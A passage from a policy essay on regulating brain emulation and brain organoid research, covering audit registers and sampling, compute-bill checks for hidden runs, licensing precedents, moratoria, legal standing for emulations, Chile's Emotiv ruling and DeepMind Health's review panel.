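| Changes to the protocol | The committee's dated approvals | Staff switched on a pain pathway first and asked later |
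| Deletions | The reason for the deletion and whoever authorised it | Somebody erased a model that had shown distress |
| Requests and refusals, for human emulations | The full record of each conversation | Staff restarted the emulation until it agreed |

The register should count every copy separately. Otherwise, Larkfield could enter the most worrying work, such as a search through 10,000 versions of a mouse brain, as a single run.

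Some of these checks are easier with software than in a hospital. A program can calculate a file's hash, a short string of characters that almost certainly changes if anyone changes the file. The committee could keep the hash of the model it approved, and the auditor could check that Larkfield ran that version. Hashes can also protect the register. If each new entry includes the hash of the entry before it, and Larkfield sends the latest hash to an outside body every night, nobody can rewrite last month's entries undetected.

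Hashes cannot show that an entry was true when somebody wrote it. A technician who runs 50 copies and records five still produces a valid hash chain. The auditor would still need access to the machines, interviews with staff, and unannounced visits.

### How many runs to check

A company may make thousands of runs a year, too many for anyone to examine closely, so the auditor would check a random sample. Suppose 2 percent of Larkfield's runs break the rules. The chance that any one randomly chosen run is clean is 0.98. The chance that 100 of them are all clean is 0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 13 percent, so the chance of finding at least one breach is

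1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

or about 87 percent. To raise this to 95 percent, she would have to check 149 runs. The calculation assumes that Larkfield has made many more runs than she samples and that she recognises a breach whenever she sees one. If she recognises only half of them, the chance for 100 runs falls to about 63 percent.

Rare breaches are much harder to find.

| Share of runs that break the rules | Chance that a sample of 100 finds at least one | Sample needed for a 95 percent chance |
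|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 59 |
| 2% | 87% | 149 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 2,995 |

Even if the auditor checks 100 runs and finds no breaches, the true breach rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 percent. In a year with 10,000 runs, that would be 300 breaches.

A simple random sample can also miss rare but important runs. If Larkfield made 9,990 runs of fly models and ten of human cortex, a sample of 100 would have only about a 10 percent chance of including any of the ten. The auditor should examine every run based on a human brain and every run that a stopping rule ended, then sample from the rest. She should draw the sample herself after Larkfield has closed the register for the period, so that nobody knows in advance which records to alter.

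### Finding the runs that are not in the log

All these figures assume that the register is complete. Suppose Larkfield made 10,000 runs, 200 of which broke the rules, and left those 200 out of the register. The auditor would find no breaches even if she checked all 9,800 registered runs. If Larkfield left out only 150 of the 200, a sample of 100 would have about a 40 percent chance of catching at least one of the other 50, compared with 87 percent if the register were complete.

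The auditor therefore needs evidence from a source outside the control of the people who write the register. Every run uses processors, and somebody usually bills for them. Suppose the entries in Larkfield's register add up to 40,000 processor hours for the year, but Larkfield's cloud provider charged for 52,000. That leaves 12,000 hours unexplained. The simplest mouse model might need about 20 processors, by Schons's estimate, so the unexplained hours could run one for 600 hours, or 25 days.

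The 12,000 hours may have an innocent explanation, such as software tests, crashed jobs, or tracing neurons through brain images, which also takes a great deal of computing. Larkfield would have to show which of these used the hours, and the auditor could check its answer against the provider's records of when each job started and how much memory it used.

If Larkfield owned its computers, the auditor could check its electricity meter instead of rental invoices. If each processor and its cooling drew one kilowatt, 12,000 hours of processor time would use 12,000 kilowatt hours, roughly what an American household uses in a year. Bank statements could also reveal payments to a second provider whose bills the company had hidden from the auditor. The auditor might learn about that second account only from an employee.

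The method is much less sensitive for small models. If the bills and the register normally differ by 1 percent, the gap is 520 processor hours a year, enough to hide 26 hours of the mouse model. A model as simple as Eon's fly can run on a laptop, and an auditor could not detect it from an electricity bill. This is tolerable for flies because the stakes are probably low, but computing will get cheaper, and a mouse model may one day be just as hard to detect.

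An auditor could compare an organoid laboratory's register with deliveries of cells and purchases of the nutrient fluid that keeps them alive. If customers experiment remotely, the connection records should show who sent signals to which organoid, and for how long.

### Trade secrets

Companies have a legitimate reason to resist audits. A good method for turning a wiring map into a working brain emulation might be a firm's only valuable asset, and anyone who understands the method well enough to audit it could use it elsewhere. If auditors leaked such methods, honest companies would lose the most because they would have disclosed the most.

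Much of the conflict is about what information leaves the company. An auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement can read the code and replace the brain model with a random network on Larkfield's own computers, without taking a copy. Financial auditors already see a company's accounts in detail and publish only an opinion. An emulation auditor should also be barred from working for the company or its rivals for some time after the audit.

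Confidentiality must not cover the findings. Otherwise a company could call an embarrassing number a trade secret, and outsiders would be no better informed than those who tried to interpret Eon's 91 percent. Before the audit, Larkfield and the auditor should therefore agree on a list of facts that she will publish whatever she finds. The list could include the number of runs and copies of each kind, the number of automatic pauses, the breaches, and any records the company refused to show. A competitor would learn little from these. If Larkfield objected to an item, someone other than Larkfield would have to settle the dispute.

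An auditor working under a contract can report that a company refused access to a room but cannot compel the company to open it. That would require legal powers of inspection, which a licence could provide. A published refusal may still worry investors and donors.

### The privacy of an emulated person

An auditor's best evidence about a human emulation may also be the most private. The translator's emulation would contain her memories, including anything her friends or her sister's patients had told her in confidence. To check whether engineers had altered the emulation's attitudes, an auditor might want to examine the parts of the model that hold them. Nobody can yet read memories out of a model this way, but people writing rules now should assume that somebody will learn how.

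Most checks do not need access to an emulation's memories. The length of a run, the number of copies and the readings on each distress marker reveal nothing about what it remembers. The auditor should start with those and open anything more personal only if they point to a breach. If the emulation can understand the question, the auditor should ask its permission first. The auditor should also be able to speak to it without the company listening, because it may have complaints that the company would rather not pass on.

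Larkfield might also use the emulation's privacy as an excuse not to show the auditor a troubling run. The emulation's independent representative should decide such cases, since she has no reason to protect the company.

An ordinary auditor might copy the evidence or repeat a calculation to check it, but with a human emulation, both could cause harm. Anyone with the right computer could run a saved state of the emulation, so an auditor who took one away would add to the copies she was supposed to be counting. Repeating a run could also repeat any distress. She should work from readings saved from the original run wherever possible, and replace a human brain model with a random network rather than a scrambled version of the same brain, which might be a damaged mind.

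### Audits of AI developers

The closest legal model is Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. California and New York already required large AI developers to publish safety information, but Illinois is the first state to make them hire an independent auditor to check their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move away from relying on companies' own documents.

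The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 and applies to developers of the most advanced AI models if they earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act also sets rules for auditors' access and for keeping and publishing results, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. An emulation law could borrow those rules, since they deal with the same conflict over secrecy.

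The Act would do almost nothing for an emulation. A start-up like Larkfield is unlikely to earn $500 million for many years. Even if it did, the protocols it would have to write and follow are for managing "catastrophic risk", which concerns what an AI system might do to the public (DLA Piper, 2026). An auditor could confirm that the company had followed every protocol without learning whose brain it had scanned, how many copies it had run or whether any had shown distress.

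Annual audits would also come late. Larkfield could run 1,000 copies of a mouse brain overnight in January, and the auditor might not hear of it until December. Under such a system, the developer also chooses and pays the auditor, so the auditor has the same reason to please its client as a commercial ethics board does. To address this problem, AB 1405, a bill introduced in California in 2025, proposed that auditors enrol with a state agency.

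A more recent idea is to place outside evaluators inside the company. In September 2026 the AI developer Anthropic committed to embedded third-party evaluators, and the head of its rival OpenAI pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An evaluator on site could notice an unapproved run in time to stop it, which matters more for an emulation than for almost any other kind of research. But these are voluntary pledges by two AI companies, made because of the dangers of advanced AI, and they don't cover companies that emulate brains.

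## Should this research need a licence?

A licensing regulator could have the power of entry that a contracted auditor lacks. If the law banned certain work without a licence, the regulator could require access to every room as a condition, and Larkfield would have to stop that work if it lost its licence. Licensing also takes time and money, and a poor scheme could delay harmless research or protect established companies from new competitors. Britain, the United States and the European Union have tried both licences and weaker controls on other sensitive research.

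### Five regimes compared

| Regime | Who is bound | Who inspects | Heaviest penalty | Private work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK embryo licences | Anyone who creates, keeps or uses a human embryo outside the body | The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority | Up to ten years in prison | Same rules as public work |
| UK animal licences | Anyone who experiments on a living vertebrate or an octopus or its relatives | The Home Office | Prison and loss of the licence | Same rules as public work |
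| US recombinant DNA rules | Holders of federal grants, and from 1977 every laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts | Mainly committees at each institution; in Cambridge, a city committee too | Loss of grants; in Cambridge, fines and closure | Voluntary unless local law says otherwise |
| US stem cell committees | Institutions that adopt the guidelines, and some state-funded projects | Usually nobody from outside | Whatever the institution or funder decides | Mostly voluntary |
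| Human Brain Project ethics programme | Partners in the project, through their grants | The project's ethics staff and the European Commission's reviewers | Loss of funding | Companies only if they were partners |

The British rules regulate an activity, while the American ones mostly follow public money.

### Embryos and animals in Britain

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in Britain in 1978. A government committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended a licensing body in 1984, and the following year two medical organisations set up a voluntary one. The voluntary body visited clinics and approved research but could not punish a clinic that ignored it. Parliament created the present authority in the 1990 Act, twelve years after the first birth.

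A laboratory now needs a licence for each embryo research project and must show that the project needs embryos. No licence can allow it to keep an embryo for more than 14 days. There is no well-known case of a British laboratory breaking that limit, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because until 2016 scientists could not keep a human embryo alive in a dish for much more than a week. By then the limit had been law for 25 years. Scientists can now get close to it, and some want to extend it. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics is reviewing the rule and asked members of the public to consider different approaches in its *Public dialogue*.

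Parliament therefore set the limit before any laboratory had a project or a business that depended on crossing it. A limit on whole human emulations would have the same advantage today. It would be harder to write, however, because there is no agreed measure of how complete an emulation is, whereas an inspector can count days.

A licence does not guarantee good work. In 2002 it emerged that a licensed fertility clinic in Leeds had mistakenly used another man's sperm instead of the husband's when treating a couple, who then had twins.

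Huntingdon Life Sciences, a company that tested products for other firms, had the animal research licences it needed in 1997, when Channel 4 broadcast secret film of its staff mistreating beagles. An undercover journalist, not an inspector, had found the abuse. Once ministers knew about it, the licensing system let them respond quickly by threatening to take away the company's permission to operate unless it improved, and the company made changes.

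Licences also let a government change its policy without passing a new law. In 1997 ministers announced that they would no longer license experiments on great apes. A regulator of emulation could likewise stop licensing a type of run as soon as evidence showed it was dangerous.

Outsiders can't easily judge how well animal research licensing works because the 1986 Act makes it a crime for officials to disclose information they received in confidence. Companies need some confidentiality, but an emulation law should let officials disclose the basic facts an auditor would publish, such as the numbers of copies and breaches.

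Britain already grades some brain research by how troubling it is. In 2011 the Academy of Medical Sciences set out three categories for experiments that put human material into animals, and the Home Office endorsed them in 2016. Ordinary work needs only the usual licences. Work that might make an animal's brain function in a more "human-like" way also needs scrutiny by an expert body. The last category is for work that lacks a compelling scientific reason or raises very strong ethical concerns. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics points out that nobody has defined "human-like" and that the guidance does not cover transplanted organoids. It wants the Home Office to update the guidance. Any graded scheme for emulation would therefore need a deadline for revising it.

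### Genetic engineering in Cambridge, Massachusetts

In 1974 a group of molecular biologists asked their colleagues worldwide to suspend some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that an altered microbe might escape and cause disease. The pause held until scientists met at Asilomar, in California, in 1975 and agreed on safety precautions. The National Institutes of Health turned these into rules in 1976, but only laboratories it funded had to follow them.

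Harvard wanted to build a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for the riskier experiments. The city council objected, asked for a pause and appointed a board of residents who did not work in the field. The residents spent months questioning scientists on both sides, then recommended that the research go ahead under the federal rules with a few extra precautions. In February 1977 the council made these requirements law for every laboratory in the city, whoever funded it.

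Biogen still opened laboratories in Cambridge in the early 1980s, and the city is now one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. Harvard and MIT probably explain most of this growth, so it doesn't show that the ordinance helped, but the ordinance clearly did not drive the industry away. Companies may even have preferred a settled local rule to a new political fight over each building.

The federal penalty hurt people who depended on grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried an experimental gene therapy on two patients abroad without his university's approval and lost federal funding. Larkfield has no grant, so that penalty would not affect it. The feared epidemics never happened, and the National Institutes of Health relaxed its rules within a few years. Cambridge is therefore a good precedent for binding companies, and the federal rules for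 loosening controls when a danger turns out to be smaller than people thought.

### Committees and registers without legal force

The American stem cell committees were a response to a problem much like Larkfield's. From 2001 the federal government refused to fund most work on new embryonic stem cell lines, so researchers turned to private and state money, which came with few federal rules. In 2005 the National Academies recommended that each institution set up a committee. Many universities did so though no law required it, which shows that voluntary rules can spread among institutions that care about their reputations. The Academies later found little evidence of how well the committees worked.

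The guidelines behind such committees can also be too vague to follow. The International Society for Stem Cell Research says there is no evidence of consciousness or pain in today's organoids. It also says researchers should be aware of ethical issues that may arise as organoids become more complex, but a company could comply with that without taking any action.

The Human Brain Project, a European programme that ran from 2013 to 2023 and cost about €600 million, is the closest of the five to emulation. Its members simulated parts of brains and built computing tools for neuroscience. The project employed ethicists throughout and kept a register where people inside or outside the project could record ethical concerns. Staff then had to consider each one and decide who should deal with it.

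A register like this costs little to run, and it gives a worried programmer somewhere to raise concerns before going to a journalist. But its contents are hard to interpret. A year with no entries may mean that there were no problems, or that staff didn't trust the people who read the register. The project's most serious dispute took place in public, when hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter in 2014 criticising its management and scientific direction. Its leadership changed the following year. The ethics programme's limited power came from European grants, so a copy of it at Larkfield would depend entirely on Larkfield's goodwill.

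### The case for waiting

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics would not legislate on organoids while they remain so simple. Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor who works with organoid researchers, makes a similar point in Undark's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions* (2026), saying that organoids are too small to be brains and lack the right architecture.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics also worries about timing. A law passed too early may impose limits that the risk doesn't justify, but waiting too long leaves scientists unsure what they may do, and a scandal in the meantime could push Parliament into a hasty ban. A law about one technology can also become obsolete or miss a similar technology that raises the same problem. The Council therefore wants the government to work out now how it could bring new biotechnologies under statute quickly, perhaps with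 general criteria that apply to several of them.

Until then, the Council relies on softer measures, such as asking companies as well as universities to keep internal project logs. It wants tissue banks, funders and regulators to discuss how to collect this information nationally. No existing body is an obvious choice to run a national register, and somebody would have to pay for it. The Council also wants funders to ask the public what limits, if any, this research should have, because nobody has yet studied British opinion on the subject.

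The Council's recommendation on tissue banks has more force. It says banks should refuse a foreign laboratory's request if the planned research would be illegal in Britain or fall below accepted British ethical standards. A bank can do this without a new law, and a laboratory that needs its tissue would have to meet those conditions. Larkfield could avoid the bank by growing organoids from its own volunteer's skin, but it could not easily replace a supply of donated brains.

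One of the main recommendations is already under way. On 29 October 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics announced that it would lead an alliance of regulators, funders, tissue banks and researchers to write guidance for organoid research. According to the Council's *New UK Stakeholder Alliance on neural organoid research formed*, the alliance will consider models that combine organoids with computers, so the guidance could cover companies that sell computing with living neurons. It would probably not cover an emulation built from a scan of a dead person's brain, because such an emulation contains no organoid.

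The main risk of waiting is that harm occurs before Parliament passes a law to prevent it. If Parliament took as long to legislate on emulation as it did on embryos, a company could run its models for twelve years after the first worrying result. Preparing options would shorten the delay, but they would not give inspectors the right to enter a building until they became law.

This risk is much greater for emulations than for organoids. Each organoid takes months to grow and has to be fed, whereas a company that gets a mouse emulation to work can make a thousand copies the same day. The Council's case for waiting is therefore reasonable for organoids in a dish, which it was asked to consider, but it does not extend to emulations.

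### Precautions where sentience is a realistic possibility

In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argues that once there is a realistic possibility that a being is sentient, people who might harm it have a duty to take precautions in proportion to the risk. Evidence and at least one credible scientific theory must support that possibility, but they need not show that the being is probably sentient.

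Birch would have experts judge whether sentience is a realistic possibility, and then have a panel of ordinary citizens judge which precautions are proportionate, because the first question depends on science and the second on values. The panel would ask whether a measure is permissible in principle, would reduce the risk enough, goes no further than necessary, and is consistent with how society treats similar risks.

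The experts would probably find a realistic possibility of sentience in Larkfield's mouse emulation if it reproduced the workings of a whole mouse brain. The panel might then reject a total ban as excessive, because Britain allows painful experiments on real mice, and a voluntary code as too weak, because those experiments require a licence. That would leave something close to the licensing system for animal experiments. Birch supports licensing in cases like this, with conditions on openness and good practice.

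He also argues that rules on artificial sentience should go further than today's technology would justify, because the technology may change faster than the law. This is the best reply to the objection that nobody has emulated a mouse yet.

The strongest objection to a licensing body is that the industry might capture it. A regulator would need the companies' own specialists to help write its licence conditions, and large companies might welcome conditions that a start-up could not afford to meet. Neuralink's animal committee shows how easily an industry can end up supervising itself when the law allows it.

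Public bodies can have a conflict of interest too. Undark reports that the US Food and Drug Administration is promoting organoids as an alternative to testing drugs on animals, and that the National Institutes of Health committed $87 million to a centre that will standardise organoid research methods. These may be good policies, but an agency with a stake in a field's success should not be the only judge of whether the field has gone too far.

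The British embryo authority's membership rules limit the influence of the professions it regulates. Neither a doctor nor an embryo researcher may chair it, and members from those professions cannot form a majority. An emulation authority could have the same rule and also bar members from holding shares in the companies it regulates. It could still depend on industry for technical advice, so it should employ its own engineers and neuroscientists, even if only a few.

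### A moratorium

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger went further in a 2021 paper, proposing a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. Governments could revise the ban earlier or extend it as knowledge improved. He worries that engineers could accidentally make software that suffers and copy it many times before anyone understood what they had done. He thinks nobody should take that risk while scientists don't know what makes a system suffer.

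One argument for restricting this research is that even a small chance of suffering matters when a company could make a million copies of a mind. Anyone who accepts this will want to stop the work until the chance is much smaller, but the argument won't persuade people who distrust small, invented probabilities.

The neuroscientists who called for a moratorium on organoids in 2019 also wanted funding to stop, according to The Swaddle's *Scientists Warn Mini‑Brains Used in Lab Research May Be Able to Feel*. One of them, Elan Ohayon, thought organoids probably had the potential to perceive or react to things, though he did not think they had human thoughts or emotions.

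A moratorium could halt useful science, and organoid research gives some idea of what could be lost. Researchers have used fused organoids to study Timothy syndrome, a rare and serious genetic condition that affects the heart and brain. They watched human neurons fail to migrate normally, a process nobody can observe in the womb, and found a drug that restored the normal pattern. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics reports that the drug is now in animal safety tests to prepare for clinical trials. A halt in 2019 would have delayed this work until scientists agreed on how to check organoids for signs of feeling, which they still have not done.

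A worldwide ban would also be hard to enforce. The 1974 pause worked because it was short, it covered only some experiments, and the researchers themselves had asked for it. A ban until 2050 would require companies to give up decades of possible profit, and they could move to any country that did not join.

Both objections are weaker against a narrower ban. Nobody can yet emulate a whole human brain, so banning the first run would not stop any current research or close any company. It would also prohibit the experiment that could do the most harm to a single being. Governments could adopt this part of Metzinger's proposal now and leave mouse and organoid research to a more flexible system.

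### Voluntary codes and advice

The *Ethics Framework* of the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes emulation research, covers personal identity, moral status, fair access, and safety and oversight. The foundation describes it as a living document on which anyone may comment. The framework says that questions about who is responsible for an emulated mind's wellbeing need answers before the technology matures. The foundation's *Ethics of Whole Brain Emulation* includes a form for registering an ethical concern, and a member of the foundation's ethics team reviews each submission.

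Nobody can enforce any of this. If a Larkfield technician used the form to report that the company was running unapproved copies, Carboncopies could write to Larkfield or publish its views, but it could not see the records or stop the run. The Human Brain Project's register had at least some influence over the people it covered, because they all had grants to protect. The form would be more useful if Carboncopies promised to pass serious reports to a regulator, once there is one, without revealing who sent them.

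Scientists who work on computing with organoids have proposed a more practical approach called embedded ethics. In *Brain organoids and organoid intelligence*, Hartung, Morales Pantoja and Smirnova (2024) want specialists from other disciplines to examine the ethics of the research as it develops. An ethicist in the laboratory might notice a problem months before an outside committee did. But she could not replace an inspector, because she would be a colleague of the people she had to question.

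A more independent proposal concerns cells that donors gave for medical research and companies now want to use for computing. Qazinform's *Lab-grown brain computers spark new ethical debate* describes an article in Nature that recommends oversight committees dedicated to biocomputing. Under this proposal, a company should first look for donors who explicitly agree to that use. If it finds none, it should ask earlier donors for fresh consent. If that also fails, a committee should decide whether the company may use existing cells. This would protect donors well, but companies would have to obey the committees only if the committees had legal powers.

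On 8 September 2026, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, published a statement on systems that combine AI with technology for reading or influencing the brain. *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (ERA Portal Austria, 2026) lists the statement's five recommendations. The group wants stronger protection for brain data and for conclusions companies draw from it, responsible development of large AI models trained on brain data, and safeguards against using such data to control people. It also wants public bodies to build expertise in the field and the Commission to check whether existing EU law is adequate.

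The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI* mainly proposes regulating the whole infrastructure through which organisations collect and reuse brain data, including devices, data pipelines, models, cloud services and business practices. This would suit emulation because Larkfield depends on outside suppliers of scans and computing power, and a regulator could place duties on them too. The group also thinks rules should match both present capabilities and plausible future ones, which is close to Birch's view.

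However, the five recommendations are about protecting people from brain technology and don't cover harm to emulations. The Commission could adopt all five and still leave Larkfield free to run a distressed mouse model for a year. The check on existing law is the most promising way to address this, because the Commission could use it to ask who would be responsible for such a model.

### From a log to a licence

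A government could regulate this research in stages under one short law. The law would make every laboratory log its work, and would include powers to require approval and then a licence. Those powers would take effect in each field only after a finding described in the law. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics would probably consider even this premature for organoids, but a compulsory log is a light burden, and without one nobody would know when to go further. The stages below are an illustration.

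| Stage | What a laboratory must do | What brings a field to this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Report each project, the source of its brain material, and the number of runs and copies | Applies from the start to all organoid and emulation work |
| Approval | Get permission from an outside committee and admit an auditor | Two independent laboratories confirm a marker of sentience in a type of organoid; for emulation, any plan to run a model of a whole mouse brain or of part of a human brain |
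| Licensing | Hold licences for the premises, the person in charge and the project, and accept unannounced inspections | Experts find a realistic possibility of sentience, or an auditor confirms that a mouse emulation works |
| Ban | Wait until Parliament has voted to allow the work | Applies from the start to whole human emulations |

A finding about one type of research should change the rules only for that type. Sergiu Pașca's laboratory at Stanford has linked four organoids into a model of the pathway that carries pain signals to the brain. The law professor Alta Charo said in KIOS's *Brain organoids are helping researchers, but their use also creates unease* (2026) that this sounds disturbing unless people understand that the network lacks the circuitry to feel pain. If a later version did show signs that it could feel pain, that would be a reason to require approval for linked organoids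 of that type. Laboratories that use single organoids to test for toxins could carry on as before.

The table requires two laboratories to confirm a marker because false alarms are common when many people look for the same thing. Suppose 40 laboratories test organoids that cannot feel anything, and the test gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

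or about 87 percent. If a second laboratory has to repeat each positive result, the chance that any false alarm survives falls to about 10 percent. The price is that the law will miss more real cases. A test that detects a real marker 80 percent of the time will detect it twice in a row only 64 percent of the time. The calculation also assumes that the two laboratories make independent mistakes, and a second laboratory will not catch an error in the test itself. One positive result should therefore be enough to pause the project that produced it, while a confirmed one changes the rules for everybody in the field.

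Companies could avoid these rules by not looking for markers, so the law would have to require tests at set intervals and make it an offence to hide the results. A company might also split a large model into pieces, each too small to need approval, and let them exchange signals over a network. The law should count connected pieces as one model.

The auditor would compare an emulation with a living brain to determine whether it had reached the licensing stage. But if a company announces that it has uploaded a mouse, the regulator should accept the claim and require a licence unless an auditor finds the claim false. This would give companies a reason to describe their models accurately.

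It should be possible to loosen the rules for a field as well as tighten them. If five years of inspections found nothing to worry about in a type of model, the regulator should have to relax the rules or publish its reasons for keeping them. Without such a duty, a licence requirement tends to outlast the danger that justified it, and scientists would have good reason to oppose introducing one.

### Who would decide

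In Britain, the Human Tissue Authority could keep the log, since it already licenses places that store brains and watches for gaps in the Human Tissue Act 2004. It would have to hire people who understand software. The Home Office has more experience judging whether an experiment justifies an animal's pain, so its inspectors could help design the licences.

A panel of scientists without shares or jobs in the industry would decide only whether a finding met the description in the law. A citizens' panel, as Birch suggests, would advise on which precautions were proportionate, and the regulator would write them into the licence. The Cambridge board shows that people with no scientific training can give such advice well if they have several months and can question experts who disagree.

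Ministers would be the weakest point in the scheme because they might ignore a finding that threatened a promising industry. The law could prevent this by making the change take effect automatically after 60 days, unless the minister gave Parliament public, written reasons for blocking it and Parliament agreed.

In the United States, a state or even a city could require every laboratory within its borders to keep a log and hold a licence without waiting for Congress, as Cambridge did for genetic engineering. Larkfield could move to another state, but it would have to leave behind staff, university partners and perhaps its supply of donated brains.

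Whoever runs the scheme should publish the list of licence holders. A cloud company could then check that Larkfield had a licence before renting it the processors for a mouse emulation, and a tissue bank could do the same before releasing a brain. Suppliers that did not check could face fines. These checks would make it harder for Larkfield to run an unlicensed emulation, even if no inspector had ever visited its laboratory.

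## Who answers for harm, and to whom?

A regulator can stop dangerous work by withdrawing a licence, but holding someone accountable for past harm usually begins with a complaint from the victim. If Larkfield's staff disabled the automatic pause on a mouse emulation and left it in distress for a weekend, the mouse could not complain. A human emulation might be able to describe what happened, but it would have no legal standing, the right to bring a case in court. The law would probably treat it as Larkfield's property, so only Larkfield could sue over damage to it.

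### Guardians, advocates and prosecutors

Children have legal rights they cannot enforce by themselves, so courts let an adult sue on their behalf. In England this adult is called a litigation friend and is usually a parent. A judge must approve any settlement, because the adult might accept a poor offer just to end the case.

A guardian could do the same for a human emulation only if the law first made the emulation a legal person. Legislatures can grant legal personhood without deciding whether the emulation feels anything. Companies are legal persons, and in 2017 New Zealand gave the Whanganui River legal personhood, with two people to speak for it. But in the United States, Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against recognising artificial intelligence as a legal person, and a court might well apply those laws to an emulation.

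American judges are unlikely to create such a right themselves. In 2018 a federal appeals court rejected an animal rights group's copyright claim on behalf of a macaque that had photographed itself. In 2022 New York's highest court voted five to two against letting an elephant in the Bronx Zoo challenge her confinement as a person could.

An advocate needs less legal authority than a guardian does. Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, an adult who cannot decide about serious medical treatment, and has no suitable relative or friend to consult, gets an independent advocate. The advocate can meet the patient in private and copy the relevant records. Doctors must take her views into account but do not have to follow them. In research on adults who cannot consent, the same Act generally bars researchers from doing anything to which the participant appears to object, even if he shows it only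 by resisting. This rule would suit emulations well, since reviewers could treat a mouse emulation's repeated attempts to escape a stimulus as an objection.

Animals have had advocates in court too. Since 2016, judges in Connecticut have been able to appoint one in cruelty cases involving cats and dogs. The Swiss canton of Zurich employed a lawyer for animals until 2010. He once represented a pike that an angler had taken about ten minutes to land, but lost the case. An emulation's advocate would need a statutory right to learn of each run, see the records, and speak to the emulation if it can speak. She would also need the right to take the company before a tribunal, because otherwise she could only complain.

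A public prosecutor can bring a case even when the victim has no standing to sue, as with animal cruelty, because a crime is an offence against the state. But a law against causing an emulation "unnecessary suffering" would be almost useless, since no prosecutor could prove beyond reasonable doubt that the emulation suffered at all. The law should instead prohibit acts that a court can establish from records, such as running an emulation without approval, disabling a stopping rule or hiding a run.

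| Who acts | What the law would have to provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | Legal personhood for the emulation, at least for bringing claims | Politically difficult, and premature for a mouse or a piece of cortex |
| Advocate | Access to the emulation and its records, and a tribunal to hear her | She may not know what the emulation wants |
| Prosecutor | An offence defined by the company's conduct | Prosecutors have other cases and may ignore this one |

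An advocate who can refer cases to a prosecutor would be enough for animal emulations. A human emulation should also have a guardian who can claim money for its care, because fines go to the state.

Until there is such a law, a donor could try to provide for her emulation through a trust like those used for pets. American states let people leave money for a pet's care and let a court appoint somebody to enforce the trust, although the pet owns nothing. But in states that follow the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute, a trust with no human beneficiary generally lasts no more than 21 years unless it is for animal care, and that limit might be too short for a mind that does not age.

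### What Chile's Supreme Court ordered

A Chilean case shows what a court can do when the person complaining does have standing. Guido Girardi, a former senator, bought an Insight headset, which records the brain's electrical activity, from the San Francisco company Emotiv. He accepted the company's terms and used a free licence that did not let him export his recordings, which Emotiv stored in its cloud. He complained that this exposed him to hacking and unauthorised reuse, and that Emotiv kept brain data for research even after a user closed the account. Emotiv answered that these risks were hypothetical, that he had consented and had never asked it to delete anything, and that the research data were anonymous and therefore outside Chile's privacy law.

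On 9 August 2023 the Supreme Court of Chile (2023) overturned a lower court's decision and found for Girardi. It relied partly on a 2021 constitutional amendment, which says the law must especially protect brain activity and information that comes from it. Girardi had promoted that amendment as a senator, according to *Chile's 2021 constitutional neurorights amendment*. The judges also applied an ordinary statute on research with human beings, which requires informed consent. They held that a customer who accepts a gadget's terms has not consented to research. The company needs specific consent that states the purpose, even if it later removes the customer's name.

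The court's orders were much narrower than Girardi's requests. It told Emotiv to delete his data, and told the public health institute and the customs authority to assess the headset, for which customs had found no import certificate. Girardi had asked for Emotiv to change its privacy policy for Chilean users and to stop selling the headset in Chile until the change was made, but the court ordered neither. It imposed no fine and awarded no damages.

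Commentators reported the case as a landmark, but scientists and lawyers dispute the need for special brain rights (Spichak 2025, *The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights*). *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity* criticises the judges for missing a chance to explain the legal basis for protecting brain data. A bill to turn the amendment into detailed rules has stalled, so the next claimant may have to argue many of the same points again.

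If Larkfield's living volunteer were in Chile, she could use the ruling to argue that Larkfield needed new consent to build an emulation from recordings she had given for another purpose. The ruling would help the engineer less, because the court was protecting a living user. Chilean procedure lets anyone bring this kind of action on behalf of the person affected. That would help an emulation that could not reach a lawyer, but only if the emulation counted as a person.

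Deletion was a sensible remedy for Girardi, but before ordering a company to delete a human emulation that has ever been run, a court should hear from the emulation's representative.

### Three ethics boards

Some technology companies have promised to answer to boards of outsiders whom they appoint themselves. DeepMind Health, the medical arm of the AI company DeepMind, gave its board the strongest powers. From 2016 it had nine independent reviewers, who signed no confidentiality agreements and could see anything except patients' records. They also had a budget to hire their own experts. The company required only that they publish an annual report, and it had no say over the contents, according to the chair, Huppert, in *A New model for oversight of technology companies?*

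The reviewers used this freedom well. They hired a security firm to examine Streams, an app that helped doctors detect kidney injury, from its code to the data centre. They published the firm's full report, which listed several minor failings, and the company began correcting them. When critics said that DeepMind Health had broken the law in its data agreement with a London hospital, the reviewers commissioned a legal opinion, which cleared the company. The data protection regulator later agreed, but found that the hospital had broken the law.

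The company still controlled some important matters. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) recorded that a DeepMind executive would make the final decision on new members. Reviewers were unpaid at first and then proposed pay of about £6,000 a year each. Because they were free to talk, nobody would tell them about confidential plans at Alphabet, the parent company of DeepMind and Google. Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* notes that members reportedly questioned their access to information and the weight of their recommendations.

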